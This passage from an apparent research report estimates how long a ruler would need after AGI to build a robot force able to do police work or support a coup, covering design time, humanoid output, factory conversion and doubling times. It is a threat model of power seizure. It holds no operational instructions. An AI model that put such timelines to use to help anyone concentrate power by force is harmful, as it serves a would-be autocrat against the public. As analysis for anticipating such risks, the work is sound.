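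Subtracting the base case's factory growth time from Lee's total gives a rough estimate of design time. The base case takes 9.2 years to reach 100 million robots and 12.5 years to reach a billion. If Lee's process takes 15 years, the middle of his range, that leaves 5.8 or 2.5 years respectively to turn the prototype into a product. If it takes ten years to reach a billion robots, no time is left for design, so Lee would have to assume faster factory growth than the base case does.

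Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, replied that the bodies may not be the problem. Companies already make thousands of humanoids a year, and she thinks these are of little use mainly because their software is poor, as was the case with self-driving cars. If AI good enough to run them appeared, many bodies would already be available, and the question would be how many robots were needed. She also asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the lack of good hands might reflect a lack of customers rather than knowledge.

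Lee answered with examples in which the last improvements took years. He said that Waymo's software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly a decade ago, but that predicting when it would reach 99.99 percent proved very hard. Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still have not, although he could think of no major breakthrough they needed. He also suggested that some abilities of the human body, such as healing a cut finger, may require a technology quite unlike steel and plastic. He noted that engineers still cannot build a bird, although they can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects.

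A ruler would escape some of these delays. Lee suspects that Starship grew slowly partly because its margins were thin, and a government building an army does not need to make a profit. It also would not need a taxi company's safety record if it did not mind hurting bystanders. It would still have to deal with breakdowns, because the ruler also needs reliable robots.

Since the lag begins with AGI, W already largely includes Cotra's premise that the software works. Her disagreement with Lee is then about whether existing robot bodies are good enough. Testing them by having skilled people operate them remotely would underrate the hardware. Holson has pointed out that operators cannot feel what the robot touches and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. An AI connected directly to the motors and sensors might do better.

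Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. Denain and Rivière note that software has often made up for simple hardware in robotics. This matters for supply because more elaborate hands use more gears. A commenter on Todd's article was less hopeful and expected robots to take 20 years to get from the laboratory to the factory. He was thinking of a machine with 240 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, which would need long calibration. The Unitree humanoid in Berman and colleagues' tests has 29. A useful robot probably needs more than that, but far fewer than 240.

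### What AI can speed up

AGI would shorten the parts of hardware development that consist of thinking. Thousands of copies could work simultaneously, comparing joint designs, writing test software and looking for the cause of a failure. They could test many designs in simulation before anyone built one, but simulation is less reliable for hands than for legs or wheels. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation carries over from simulation to reality more easily because small position errors rarely matter and the robot has no contact forces to manage.

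Collecting training data takes physical time, but robots can share the work. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* identifies data as the current constraint, citing an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for robot manipulation use about 1 percent of the computing used to train leading models in other fields. A task can require little data, and Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of it for most of its household challenges. At nine hours each, a thousand tasks would take 9,000 hours, which a hundred robots working around the clock could finish in four days.

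Data on people who resist is harder to get. A developer can pay volunteers to struggle with a robot, but they won't fight the way someone who fears for his life would. Vision of Humanity reports that China trains robots for combat in dedicated centres and that the drone war in Ukraine has produced a lot of battlefield data. However, drone footage contains little about how to handcuff someone inside a home.

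Field trials for common faults can also go quickly. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A hundred robots each making ten attempts a day could do this in three days. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trial, so a robot tested in a dry summer might still get stuck in a wet November.

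Wear testing is the hardest part to speed up. A hundred robots running for three months accumulate 25 years of operation, but no joint has run for more than three months, so a seal that always fails after eight months would pass. Engineers can make parts fail sooner with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they can infer the normal lifespan from this only if they know how the extra stress shortens it. For a new material or an unfamiliar kind of joint, they may not know this until some of the first robots have aged in normal use.

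Each redesign also requires new parts. It is reasonable to allow three months to design a generation of hardware and order its parts, three months to build a few hundred robots and six months to test them. AGI might cut the first three months to weeks, but suppliers would still have to make tools and castings. Six months is already a short test for a robot that should last three years.

### A range for W

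The following range is this report's own estimate, not a published forecast. It applies to a ground robot that can do most police work.

| Case | W | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 year | AGI controls existing robots well, and one redesign makes them strong and durable enough |
| Central | 3 years | Engineers need three generations of hardware |
| High | 10 years | A useful design depends on a new idea in touch, materials or actuators |

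The low case assumes that Binder and Cotra are right about existing hardware and that the ruler accepts simple grippers and frequent repairs. A year leaves time for only one generation. The low case becomes more plausible the later AGI arrives, because robot makers will keep improving their products until then. It is also more suitable for a coup, since the robots would have to work for only a few weeks.

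In the central case, the first generation fixes known faults, such as weak hands and short battery life. Trials against people who resist then reveal other faults, which the second generation corrects. The third makes the robot cheaper to build and easier to repair, work that Lee's examples suggest people underestimate. Some of these stages could overlap, but a failed wear test could easily use up the time saved. Three years is near the lower end of the 2.5 to 5.8 years inferred from Lee's estimate, as one would expect if AGI did the design work.

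The high case starts from Brooks' figure of 10 to 20 years for a new research idea. If AGI halved that time, a laboratory demonstration would take 5 to 10 years, and three generations of development would bring the total to 8 to 13 years. The high case uses 10 years, a round figure within that range, but W could be longer if the missing idea proved especially hard to find.

Forecasts on Metaculus are a partial check. As of October 2026, its forecasters expected commercially available robots to assemble IKEA furniture on their own by November 2029 and a personal computer by February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to build a small house by August 2032. In June, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* was August 2030, six months later than the October estimate. Only 16 to 32 people had forecast on each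 question.

Building a house requires tools, strength, outdoor work and long sequences of steps, so it is the closest of these tasks to what a robot force would need. If AGI arrived at the start of 2028, the forecast date for the house would be 4.6 years later. The forecasters presumably allow for AGI arriving later or never, so their date would probably be earlier if they knew it was coming then. That brings the estimate closer to the central case, although a robot building a house doesn't have to deal with an opponent.

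Replacing the two-year placeholder with three years raises the base-case lag from 7.9 to 8.9 years. The lag is 6.9 years in the low case and 15.9 years in the high case.

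## Starting capacity and the first new factories

Expansion begins once the design is ready, so the starting capacity, P, is usually larger than today's output. If AGI arrives in 2028 and engineers need three years to finish the design, P is the output in 2031. An analyst has to project current output to that date, which is fairly easy for established types of robot but hard for humanoids.

### Current output and its trend

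Denain and Rivière estimated output in 2025 and the growth trend from 2022 to 2025 for five types of robot.

| Type of robot | 2025 output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robotic arms have the longest record. They could not patrol a city, but they show how slowly a mature robot industry can grow. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and will install 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 8 percent a year, annual installations double roughly every nine years.

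Quadruped output has grown quickly, and from a larger base than humanoid output. Customers buy quadrupeds for practical jobs, and Chinese makers have cut prices to less than a tenth of what the American manufacturer Boston Dynamics charges. Denain and Rivière consider the quadruped output trend more reliable than the humanoid one and project about 500,000 quadrupeds a year by the end of 2027.

They distrust the humanoid trend for two reasons. First, the numbers are so small that one customer can still shift the world total. For example, the manufacturer AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's Chinese theme parks by the end of 2026, equal to 6 percent of all the humanoids made in 2025. Second, it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million.

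The other reason is that the laboratories and publicity seekers who buy most humanoids need only a limited number, so sales could stall before robots become good enough for ordinary work. But the trend could continue, because low demand has so far given makers little reason to build automated production lines. If output kept doubling every six months, there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031, a projection that Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than those for other robots.

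### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. GDN Online (2026) reports that another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100, up from 5,100. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts may differ partly because of how each source defines a humanoid, since some companies in these rankings also make two-armed robots on wheels.

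Growth continued in the third quarter. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the quarter and more than 38,000 in the year so far (ITHome, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). If the last quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, and output will have doubled about every seven months since 2025, slightly slower than the earlier trend. Some forecasters expected much less. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected China to sell around 28,000 humanoids in the whole year.

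Most of these robots still do not do factory work. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and training-data collection accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of the year. Service and guide work accounted for about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from places such as parks, shops and reception desks, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept. TechNode (2026), by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent. The two figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for performances.

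Starting capacity also depends on the size of the robots. Counterpoint Research says small humanoids are especially popular for performances and research. A small robot built to dance would struggle to restrain an adult, so its factory counts fully towards P only if the maker can switch the factory to a larger design. A strict analyst might count only robots built for industrial work, such as the Walker S series from the Chinese company UBTech, which expects to ship 5,000 of them in 2026. Counting only those 5,000 instead of all 54,000 would lower today's starting capacity by more than three doublings.

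### Projecting P to the start of the expansion

The base case uses Denain and Rivière's projection of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. The 2026 figures fit this projection well. Third-quarter shipments ran at an annual rate of 64,000, which would reach 200,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled about every ten months.

Market researchers expect slower growth. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030. At that rate, the number would double about every 16 months and reach only about 100,000 in 2027. IDC (2026), another market research firm, also expects slightly more than half a million in 2030. A reasonable P is therefore 100,000 to 200,000 for an expansion that starts around the end of 2027, and about 500,000 for one that starts in 2030. In the base case, raising P from 200,000 to 500,000 cuts the growth time from 5.2 to 3.9 years.

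Growth in output before the expansion partly makes up for a long design time. If ordinary demand raises output by 70 percent during an extra year of design, as the Smart Analytics forecast implies, the expansion starts from a higher level and takes about nine months less. The extra year then delays the robot force by only about three months. This works only if the factories can switch to the finished design and the ruler controls them.

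### Chinese and American starting capacity

Nearly all humanoid factories are in China. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 to Chinese companies, which means all other companies together shipped fewer than 600 robots. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of the world total by both firms' counts. Estimates of the Chinese share for 2025 range from about 85 percent, which Fortune attributes to the bank Barclays, to 95 percent, which is IDC's figure. The American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids that year.

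These shares describe where the sellers are based. China is also the largest user, with more than 80 percent of the humanoids installed in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). A government could more easily seize robots already working in its own country than import them during a crisis.

China's lead is smaller in industrial arms than in humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics reports that China installed 354,000 arms in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, while the United States installed 38,500. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of China's new arms, and foreign companies supplied the rest. Companies outside China therefore have much more experience of making robots in volume than the humanoid figures suggest.

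For an American ruler, the starting capacity P could still be very low. Starting from 2,000 robots a year instead of 200,000 raises the growth time needed to build ten million robots from 5.2 years to 11.8. The ruler could import Chinese robots at first, but China could stop selling them.

One new factory could raise starting capacity. In October 2026 Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a former car line in Fremont, California. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the line is meant to produce a million robots a year and that most of the equipment is in place. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has set a long-term target of ten million a year for a second plant under construction in Texas.

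Tesla has not said how many Optimus robots it has built. According to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, Musk warned that it would take "at least a year, maybe a little more" to reach 20,000 robots a week. He expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. Tesla plans to use the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect training data.

If the Fremont line reaches a million robots a year, an American expansion starting from that capacity could build ten million robots in three years. If the line stalls at 10,000 a year, the same expansion would take 9.4 years, so the output of a single factory could change the date for the United States by more than six years.

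Chinese companies have announced smaller near-term targets. UDN's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長* reports that Unitree aims to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026 and that UBTech plans to make more than 10,000 for industry in 2026 and 2027. These targets are closer to current production than Tesla's, so they are better evidence about P. An announced capacity should count only once the factory has produced at that rate.

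### How long the first factories take

The start-up delay, S, covers more than putting up a building. The builder has to install precision equipment and check that it works, develop the production process and train the workers. Denain and Rivière estimate how long this takes if demand is huge and money is no object:

| Type of project | Time to first output |
|---|---|
| New factory in China | 6 to 9 months |
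| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Car plant refitted in the United States | 6 to 10 months |

Their Chinese figure relies heavily on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Most Chinese factories take 10 to 12 months. For refits, they cite Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which switched from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. That plant was still making cars after the switch, so a change from cars to robots could take longer.

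The Fremont line is a more direct test. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Musk announced in January 2026 that two car models would end production there, that the last cars left the line in early May and that Tesla reported its first production robots on 21 October. The first robots came about nine months after the announcement and less than six months after the last cars. The company cleared the old line in 46 days. Tesla had probably started planning before January, so the true delay may be longer than nine months.

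The growth time already includes the slow increase after the first output, so adding the year of ramp-up expected at Fremont to S would count that increase twice.

A good choice for S is therefore six to nine months for China, about the same for a Western country that converts car plants, and at least two years for a Western country that has to build from nothing. Raising S in the base case from nine months to two years adds 15 months to the lag.

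AGI would probably shorten S less than it shortens later construction, because there would be few capable robots when the first factories go up. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make a scale-up two to ten times faster than past ones, partly because robots could build factories around the clock. For the first factories, AI could plan the site and find faults in the process, but people would still do most of the physical work and suppliers would still have to deliver the machines. Binder puts current best practice for a large industrial site at about six months, so even a perfectly managed project may not take much less than that at first.

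Existing factories can keep working during the delay. At 200,000 robots a year, they would make 150,000 in nine months, which is enough for a coup but only 1.5 percent of a fleet of ten million. Extra shifts could raise output if the factories had enough parts.

### The space needed for ten million robots a year

Denain and Rivière also estimate how much factory space a large robot industry would need. They start with RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory that belongs to the American robot maker Agility.

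1. RoboFab makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year and has a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that the target is too optimistic and use 60 percent of it, or 6,000.
2. Dividing 6,000 robots by 70,000 square feet gives about 0.09 robots per square foot per year.
3. Ten million robots a year would therefore need about 110 million square feet, roughly the space of 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

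The weak point in this estimate is the figure of 6,000 robots a year, because RoboFab has never made anywhere near that many. At its current rate of at most 500 a year, making ten million robots a year would take at least 1.4 billion square feet of factory space. But RoboFab's output is mostly limited by a lack of orders and the need for better robots, so its current rate is weak evidence of how many robots the space could produce. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, which suggests that the estimate of 0.09 robots per square foot is realistic for a factory in full production.

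Building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 workers. Running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, based on battery and car factories. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, the whole industry would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect large factories to need fewer people for the same space, and they think most of the jobs would not require advanced skills.

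The base case needs somewhat less space. Its factories are making robots at a rate of 7.1 million a year when the fleet reaches ten million. At the same density, that takes about 79 million square feet, or 14 of those plants.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd estimates that the world's car factories, if converted, could be making a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. They now make about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so factories making the same weight of robots would produce 1.7 billion a year. Todd assumes that converting the factories would halve this capacity, which leaves about 840 million, and rounds up. He expects growth to be much slower if manufacturers have to build new factories instead.

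An estimate based on floor space is much lower. If car plants make 0.1 cars per square foot a year, they cover about 900 million square feet worldwide. At Denain and Rivière's figure for robot output per square foot, that space would produce about 81 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's estimate.

The two methods differ because they assume different limits on production. Weight is a good guide if the limit is how much metal and plastic a factory can process. Floor space is a better guide if the limit is assembly, because even a light robot has dozens of motors, gears and sensors to fit. Tesla's plans are more favourable to Todd. The company hopes to make a million robots a year in space that used to produce two of its slower-selling car models. If it succeeds, floor space will have been too pessimistic a measure.

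The commenter on Todd's article who expected robots to take 20 years to reach the factory also objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, which often fill the surrounding region, as they do around Volkswagen's plant in Wolfsburg. A shortage of one part, such as memory chips, can stop the whole plant. Converting only the final assembly hall would therefore leave it without the parts to build robots. The commenter also thought robots were closer to surgical robots or chip-making equipment than to cars, because their joints need tight tolerances.

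This objection is stronger on suppliers than on precision. The commenter described such machines as hand-built in laboratories, but AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). But Infobae reports that Tesla calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoids exists. Some suppliers are converting along with the factories. In September Tesla approved three companies, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, to mass-produce parts for the robot. All three are Chinese, which would be a problem for an American government in a conflict with China.

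The wartime record offers some support for Todd. In the Second World War, car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years. Governments could order them to switch, and a ruler who wanted a robot army might have the same power. Another commenter suggested that a war effort could multiply robot output tenfold each year, but none of the cases that Denain and Rivière list reached fivefold.

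A robot force needs far fewer than a billion machines a year. At that rate, factories would make ten million robots in four days. Even on the less favourable estimate, based on floor space, a ruler who wanted ten million robots a year would have to convert only about an eighth of the world's car factories. The objections about parts, especially the reducers in the joints, still apply at this smaller scale, but finding enough buildings does not look like a serious obstacle.

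### Why a consumer economy cannot switch at once

Factories that make robots also need steel, machine tools and electricity. The second part of Binder's series models how long the United States would take to expand all of these together after robots and AI had replaced its human workers. He divides the economy into 71 sectors and assumes that each keeps using today's techniques. Each sector can produce only as much as its installed equipment allows, and other sectors have to make any new equipment.

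The economy cannot switch to rapid growth immediately because it mostly serves consumers. It has many houses, shops and hospitals, but it makes too little machinery and metal for rapid growth. Steelworks need more machines to expand, and machine makers need more steel to build those machines. Binder keeps consumption at its present level throughout, so nobody becomes poorer, and an imaginary planner invests the rest.

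The planner's best strategy hardly depends on the final product. According to what economists call the turnpike theorem, the quickest way to produce a lot of anything over a long enough period is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end. In the same way, a driver on a long journey saves time by going out of his way to reach a motorway. A ruler who wanted hundreds of millions of robots would therefore spend the first years mainly on machinery, metals and construction.

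Machinery and metal output double within months in the model because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take much longer because they already make up a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare capacity to redirect towards them, and because power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy because every other industry needs energy.

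| Scenario | Utilities double after | Reach four times after | Reach eight times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing workers costs nothing | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Replacing workers has a realistic cost | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Realistic cost, and all equipment runs day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The cost of replacing workers makes little difference, but running equipment around the clock saves almost two years on the first doubling. The second doubling is faster than the first because by then the economy has the right mix of industries. These figures assume that new equipment works as soon as somebody pays for it. Realistic construction delays lengthen the fastest case from 2.4 years to about four.

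Binder also checked whether the planner could save time by scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment. Even if nothing was lost, this brought the first doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most. Most of this capital is already making things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. This is consistent with Todd, because converting car plants could greatly expand a robot industry that is still very small, even though it would do little for the electricity supply.

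### Binder's count of robots

If all equipment runs day and night, the number of robots in the model starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The base case has only 4.3 million robots after four years of growth. Building 20 million in four years, starting from 200,000 a year, would require output to double about every seven months.

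Binder's model reaches this speed partly because it omits some constraints. It assumes a price of $30,000 per robot and treats robots as one use of the economy's general output, so a shortage of a particular part, such as a gearbox, cannot slow production. The main model also has no start-up delay, and Binder says his robot count should be adjusted for the time before the first factories open. He considers the result broadly comparable with the higher end of Epoch's projections for 2030, which do include components and factory construction. This makes 20 million robots in four years more believable, but four years is still closer to a fast case than to a central one.

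The slow growth of electricity matters less for a robot force than for the economy as a whole. At $30,000 each, ten million robots would cost $300 billion, about 1 percent of a year's American output. Tesla's humanoid uses 0.3 kilowatts, according to Todd, so ten million running at once would draw three gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. A ruler could build and power that force long before the economy had doubled. A hundred million robots would cost $3 trillion, and the state of the wider economy would matter much more.

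### How much the starting investment matters

Binder also gives a simpler model that shows why a small beginning could be enough. Suppose investors build a fully automated group of factories next to the ordinary economy. The ordinary economy puts a fixed share of its output, i, into these factories every year, and the factories reinvest everything they make. Their capital then grows at the self-reproduction rate, r, on top of the yearly investment from outside. If it takes q dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year, the automated factories match the output of the ordinary economy after

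t = ln(1 + r × q/i) ÷ r

At that point total output has doubled. The investment share is inside the logarithm, just as the starting capacity is in the fleet formula, so even a large change in the share has a modest effect on the doubling time. Binder calculates that investing 13 percent of output each year doubles the economy in about five years. He treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit because it is about what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing. Investing 0.1 percent, a share 130 times smaller, doubles the economy in about twelve years.

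A tenth of a percent of American output is about $30 billion a year, which one large company can afford. Infobae reports that Tesla expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026 across Optimus, robotaxis and other projects. The automated factories in Binder's model can grow from such a small sum only because they need no human workers. A company investing that much in 2026 still had to hire people to build and run its factories, so it could not expect to grow at anything like the self-reproduction rate.

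## How fast production doubles

The doubling time, d, depends on whether people or robots are building the robots. Evidence about production by people comes mostly from wars, when governments pushed factories to expand as fast as they could. Nobody has observed the doubling time when robots build robots, so estimates come from calculations about fully automated factories. A ruler who started soon after AGI would begin with human workers and replace them with robots as the number of robots grew.

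### People building robots

A demand shock is a sudden jump in demand, such as one caused by a war, that makes producers expand faster. Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after six demand shocks. Their figures are multipliers, so 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
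|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |

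Denain and Rivière consider an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 times typical of the cases most like robots, a range that leaves out rubber and drones. Rubber production grew fastest partly because it started from almost nothing, and even with plenty of government money the industry took four years to build. Drone production accelerated least, although drones are the only robots on the list. The world total may understate the acceleration, since production for Ukraine began in small workshops and passed two million drones a year.

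Denain and Rivière estimate doubling times for robots by multiplying each industry's current annual growth by this range of 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped output, for example, doubles every ten months, so it grows 2.3 times a year. Multiplying by 1.4 gives growth of 3.2 times a year, which doubles output in about seven months, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 5.1 times a year, which doubles it in about five. Their estimates are 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature types such as drones and wheeled robots. The same calculation for robotic arms alone gives roughly 10 to 20 months, because arm production has been growing so slowly.

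This method assumes that a shock speeds up a fast-growing industry by the same factor as a slow-growing one. American tanks are the only case in the table that tests this assumption. Their output was already growing by a factor of 2.57 a year, and that growth still sped up by a factor of 1.7.

Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid output doubles every nine months by the end of 2027 and then accelerates, reaching 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Their estimates are lower when they also count the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of parts. They then think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well.

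Suppose building factories takes the first nine months of those three years. Output would then have to double every seven to nine months to rise from 200,000 a year to the clearly achievable range, and every five or six months to reach the plausible range. All these rates are faster than the one-year doubling in the base case, even though Denain and Rivière assume no help from advanced AI. With a doubling time of eight months, the growth time for ten million robots falls from 5.2 years to 3.8.

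Popular products have grown more slowly in peacetime than wartime production did. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. The wartime figures are therefore a better guide for a government that can command its manufacturers than for a company that has to find customers, although robots that could do most manual work might create more demand than any war has.

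### What AI managers could add

AI could speed up factories before robots replace the people in them. Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage in which workers wear cameras and microphones and an AI advises them on each task. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold, in three steps:

1. AI brings the average worker close to the level of the best, which roughly doubles output. Studies of mostly manual jobs find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
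2. AI runs every firm as well as the top firms, which triples output.
3. People who lose office jobs take up manual work, which doubles it again.

Multiplying the three gains gives a twelvefold increase, which they round down to ten. The steps probably overlap, since a top firm is productive partly because it employs good workers. The third step would also do little for robot makers, who need fewer than 200,000 people to build and run factories for ten million humanoids a year. A threefold gain seems more realistic for them, but it would require suppliers to deliver three times as many parts.

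Such a gain would happen once. Afterward, output would again grow only as fast as manufacturers could add equipment. The gain therefore belongs in the formula's starting capacity. Tripling the starting capacity in the base case cuts the growth time from 5.2 years to 3.7.

### Forethought's two estimates for robots building robots

Once robots can do all the physical work, the number of factories no longer depends on how many people can staff them. Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates of how fast robots would then multiply. Both assume today's machines and unlimited cheap AI to control them.

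The first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can pay for a copy of itself in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion, so a copy would take about two years. Davidson and Hadshar print both figures as "bn", but they must be trillions, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all private American equipment and buildings at about $27 trillion. The mistake does not affect the ratio. Their summary table also mistakenly divides value added by capital, although their worked example correctly divides capital by value added.

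They then adjust the two years:

- Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little.
- Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making equipment, and the estimate leaves it out. Davidson and Hadshar think running the factories day and night would more than make up for this.
- Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

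The result is a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from the last adjustment, which is the least certain. The two-year figure is slightly too long, because it ignores the output of new factories while the rest are under construction. With continuous reinvestment, the capital would double in 1.4 years, or about 1.7 if 8 percent of it wore out each year.

A larger problem is that manufacturing depends on other industries for electricity, ore and transport, and those industries need equipment of their own. A factory cannot copy itself faster than these suppliers can grow unless it diverts their output from other customers.

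In their second estimate, Davidson and Hadshar calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. They imagine that capable robots suddenly appear and have to multiply without human help. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and be twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months.

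They consider five months too short for two reasons. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over about ten years. If the owner had to recover that cost within one year, the charge would be ten times higher. Building factories within weeks would also be extremely expensive and may be impossible. Both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise the estimate to one to two years. They then cut it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay might make up half the cost of a robot.

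Davidson and Hadshar say that a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months, enough to cover a fivefold rise in factory costs. The correct figure is 4.8 times, slightly too little to cover that rise. Their conclusion still holds, because the factory accounts for only part of a robot's price.

The payback method, to which Davidson and Hadshar give less weight, has a deeper weakness. A robot's earnings show how much its owner can afford to spend, but not whether anyone can make the machines he wants. Binder assumes a cheaper robot that pays for itself in six weeks, yet his automated economy takes most of a year to double.

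Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent figures for the initial doubling time. In the main text they put it "on the order of a year", and in the forum version they say robots could copy themselves about once a year. They end the appendix by putting it at "a few years", although both calculations there give about one year. The difference matters for the lag, because in the base case the growth time is 5.2 years if the doubling time is one year and 10.9 years if it is three. The calculations support one year better, but they are rough enough that two would not be surprising.

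### Binder's calculation for a whole economy

Binder's method includes the suppliers that Forethought's first estimate leaves out. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 2017 American tables, with 398 industries, and adds data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. Binder then looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made:

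x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- x is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
- Ax is the materials that the industries use up.
- Dx is the equipment that replaces what has worn out.
- gBx is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at the rate g.

In an imaginary economy with one industry, the industry uses up 40 cents of its own product for each dollar of output and spends 10 cents replacing old equipment, which leaves 50 cents to invest. If it takes 60 cents of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the industry can grow at 0.5/0.6, or 0.83 a year, and it doubles in ten months.

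With 398 industries, the growth rate also depends on each industry's share of output. In the fastest-growing mix Binder finds, machinery rises from 1.1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from under 5 percent to almost 20 percent. He stressed in a reply to a commenter that his rate assumes today's technology and an economy already arranged to grow.

The next table gives Binder's results for plants that run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. The central case assumes a $30,000 robot and computers about as efficient as the human brain.

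| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times more | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Central cost, with higher mining and fuel costs | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| The same, with delays before new equipment works | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

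Binder does not combine the tenfold computing costs with mining and delays, but together they would push the doubling time above a year and a half. Computing could also cost more than ten times his central figure, because plausible values for the brain's computing power, which he uses in his estimate, span a factor of 10,000. He concedes that thousandfold higher computing costs could slow growth a great deal, but he expects those costs to fall quickly.

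Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data and assuming free labour and today's working hours. Doubling times ranged from 1.0 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. The 18 countries did not include China, which makes almost all of the world's humanoids.

No real economy has grown nearly this fast. According to the forum discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, South Korea's stock of physical capital once grew by about 13 percent a year, which doubles it in 5.6 years. A contributor argued that today's technology could not multiply the capital stock tenfold in ten years at an acceptable cost, although better technology might.

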